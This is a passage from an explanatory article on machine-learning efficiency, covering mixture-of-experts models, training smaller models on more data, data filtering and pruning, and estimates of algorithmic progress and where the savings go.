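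It is not obvious whether the total or the active parameter count determines what the model can learn. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers that used a model's internal signals to judge whether statements were true. Probes on Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which has 34.7 billion parameters and 3 billion active, had an error of 0.044. The trend for dense models in the same family gives 0.028 at the total size and 0.089 at the active size. If that trend is a power law, the model's error matches that of a dense model with about 13 billion parameters. The same calculation for Gemma 4 26B-A4B gives about 15 billion. Both estimates are well above the models' active counts, though a probe's error measures only one aspect of a model.

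How much data a model needs also seems to depend on more than its active parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated text than dense ones do. The largest model in the experiments had a billion active parameters out of 8.5 billion in total, and its training budget was 20 billion tokens. That is 20 tokens per active parameter, the usual compute-optimal ratio, but only 2.4 per parameter overall. Experts that are inactive for most tokens can still memorise the ones they receive. A mixture of experts therefore reduces the compute that a large N requires, but not by much the data.

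### Training a smaller model on more data

Heavy use favours a smaller model trained on more than the compute-optimal amount of data. To find how much smaller, Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss a developer wants and the number of tokens, U, that the model will process after training, then searched for the N and D that reach this loss with the least total compute, 6ND + 2NU. No simple formula gives the answer when U is above zero, so they solved the problem numerically.

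| Compute-optimal model to match | Tokens processed in use | Best model | Training data | FLOPs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 100 billion | 6 billion | ×1.18 | – |
| 13 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 7 billion | – | 17% |
| 30 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 13.6 billion | ×2.84 | 28% |

The savings in money can be larger than the savings in FLOPs. Sardana's team assumed that chips reach about 50 per cent of their peak speed in training but only 1 per cent when generating answers, because they then spend most of their time waiting for memory. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters takes 1.3 per cent more FLOPs than the best alternative but costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest one.

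The approach works only if small models keep learning from very large amounts of text. To check, the team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others did so up to the largest amounts tested, which were at most 1,000. But the extra text helped less than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. The savings in the table are only approximate because they use the original 2022 constants, which came from a faulty fit.

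Developers now train small models on far more data per parameter than they used to. Meta trained the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 1 trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter, and Llama 2 at the same size on 2 trillion. It trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, leading models now train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data, because they also have to generate so much text during reinforcement learning.

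This changes the ratio of model size to dataset size more than any other method here, but the two still grow together. A developer who wants a lower loss at the same level of use needs both a larger model and more text.

### Choosing the examples

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued that extra data brings small returns because most new examples repeat what the network has already learned. A developer who picked only informative examples might therefore escape the power law.

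In theory, the error of a perceptron, a single unit that sorts inputs into two classes, falls in proportion to 1/D when its D training examples are chosen at random. Keeping only a fixed share of the examples, such as the half closest to the boundary between the classes, eventually gives the same power law. These are the hardest examples to classify. If the share kept shrinks as the original collection grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

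The result depends on ranking the examples almost perfectly. The ranking comes from a partly trained model, and if that model's boundary is 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24 per cent of a large collection brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 per cent. When data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better than keeping the hard ones, because the model has not yet learned the basics. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch between easy and hard examples.

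Real datasets gave smaller gains. On ImageNet, most of the existing rankings that Sorscher's team tried did poorly. The team built a new one that grouped similar pictures and treated those far from the centre of their group as hard, which let them drop about 20 per cent of the images with almost no loss of accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which rank examples by a score cannot beat the power law when they keep 30 per cent of the data or less, the range where the theory predicts the largest gains.

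Filtering web text clearly helps language models at moderate scale. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion selected tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample. Dwarkesh Podcast compared open datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOPs. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold.

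These gains may shrink as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens of raw web text and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of it. They trained models of many sizes, repeating the text as often as it helped. At 15 million parameters, four of the filtered versions produced better models than the raw text did, even after 100 billion tokens of training. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw text eventually produced better models than all five.

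Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with their words in random order to the training data. This hurt the smallest model, but with enough training the model with 330 million parameters did better on most of these mixtures than without the shuffled pages. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, and a large model can use that information without learning the false word order.

Filtering therefore partly makes up for a small N, but strict filters leave too little text for the largest models. One widely used filter keeps 3.8 trillion tokens of a 240-trillion-token collection, while a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion. Mohri's team estimates that training on the whole collection could become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOPs. That is about a thousand times the estimated training computation of GPT-6 Astra, so developers have good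 reason to filter for now.

In their survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that sophisticated selection methods can use so much memory or time that they move the bottleneck instead of removing it. Sorscher's approach also needs a larger collection to choose from each time, so it reduces the number of examples a model trains on but not the number that someone has to gather.

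### Less computation for the same result

Better designs and training methods steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took image networks published from 2012 to 2019 and counted the FLOPs needed to train each one to AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1 per cent.

| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOPs per epoch | Total reduction |
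|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | ×11 | ×0.38 | ×4.3 |
| MobileNet, 2017 | ×8.2 | ×1.35 | ×11 |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | ×4.5 | ×5.5 | ×25 |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | ×22 | ×2.0 | ×44 |

GoogLeNet takes over twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but needs an eleventh of the passes through the data to match its accuracy. By 2019, training to that accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Chips following Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period, and the two gains multiply. The factor of 44 is slightly generous, because AlexNet almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those would give a factor of 30.

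Most estimates for language models are higher, but they vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale. It uses three families of Llama models to work out how much extra computation alone raises the score, and credits the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead tests individual innovations and adds up the gains. An earlier estimate, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drew on 231 language models.

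| Estimate | Period | Yearly cut in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image networks | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Earlier estimate from 231 language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language models | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small language models | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | up to 2025 | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |

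Gundlach's team also found that most of the gain depends on scale. At 2023 budgets, about 10^22 FLOPs, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, including a factor of 352 from replacing older recurrent networks with transformers and a factor of 3.7 from the 2022 correction to the split between N and D. Both advantages grow with the budget. At 10^16 FLOPs the total gain might be only about 20-fold. The team extrapolated these figures from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the large-scale total is uncertain.

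### Where the savings go

Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to get better models, so total spending has risen, though it would have fallen if they had kept performance fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives figures showing that the price of running a model with a given ability has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training computation for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, while efficiency improves two- to sixfold.

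This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the spending, since investors might have paid for larger models anyway. But many improvements were useful mainly because they made larger models possible. The Dwarkesh Podcast argues that this was the main contribution of better model designs, since methods such as mixture of experts and more stable training removed obstacles to scaling. Similarly, developers get most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured only by using more computation.

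Efficiency savings do reduce total resource use when something outside the developer's control limits the model's size. When Han and colleagues wrote *Deep Compression*, Apple's App Store would not download apps over 100 MB without Wi-Fi, and some of the chips Iandola's team had in mind could hold less than 10 MB.

If budgets for large models were capped, better methods would keep raising what a fixed amount of computation can do, so the models could still improve without costing more. But if most past gains depended on scale, this progress would probably be slower than the yearly figures for the largest models suggest.
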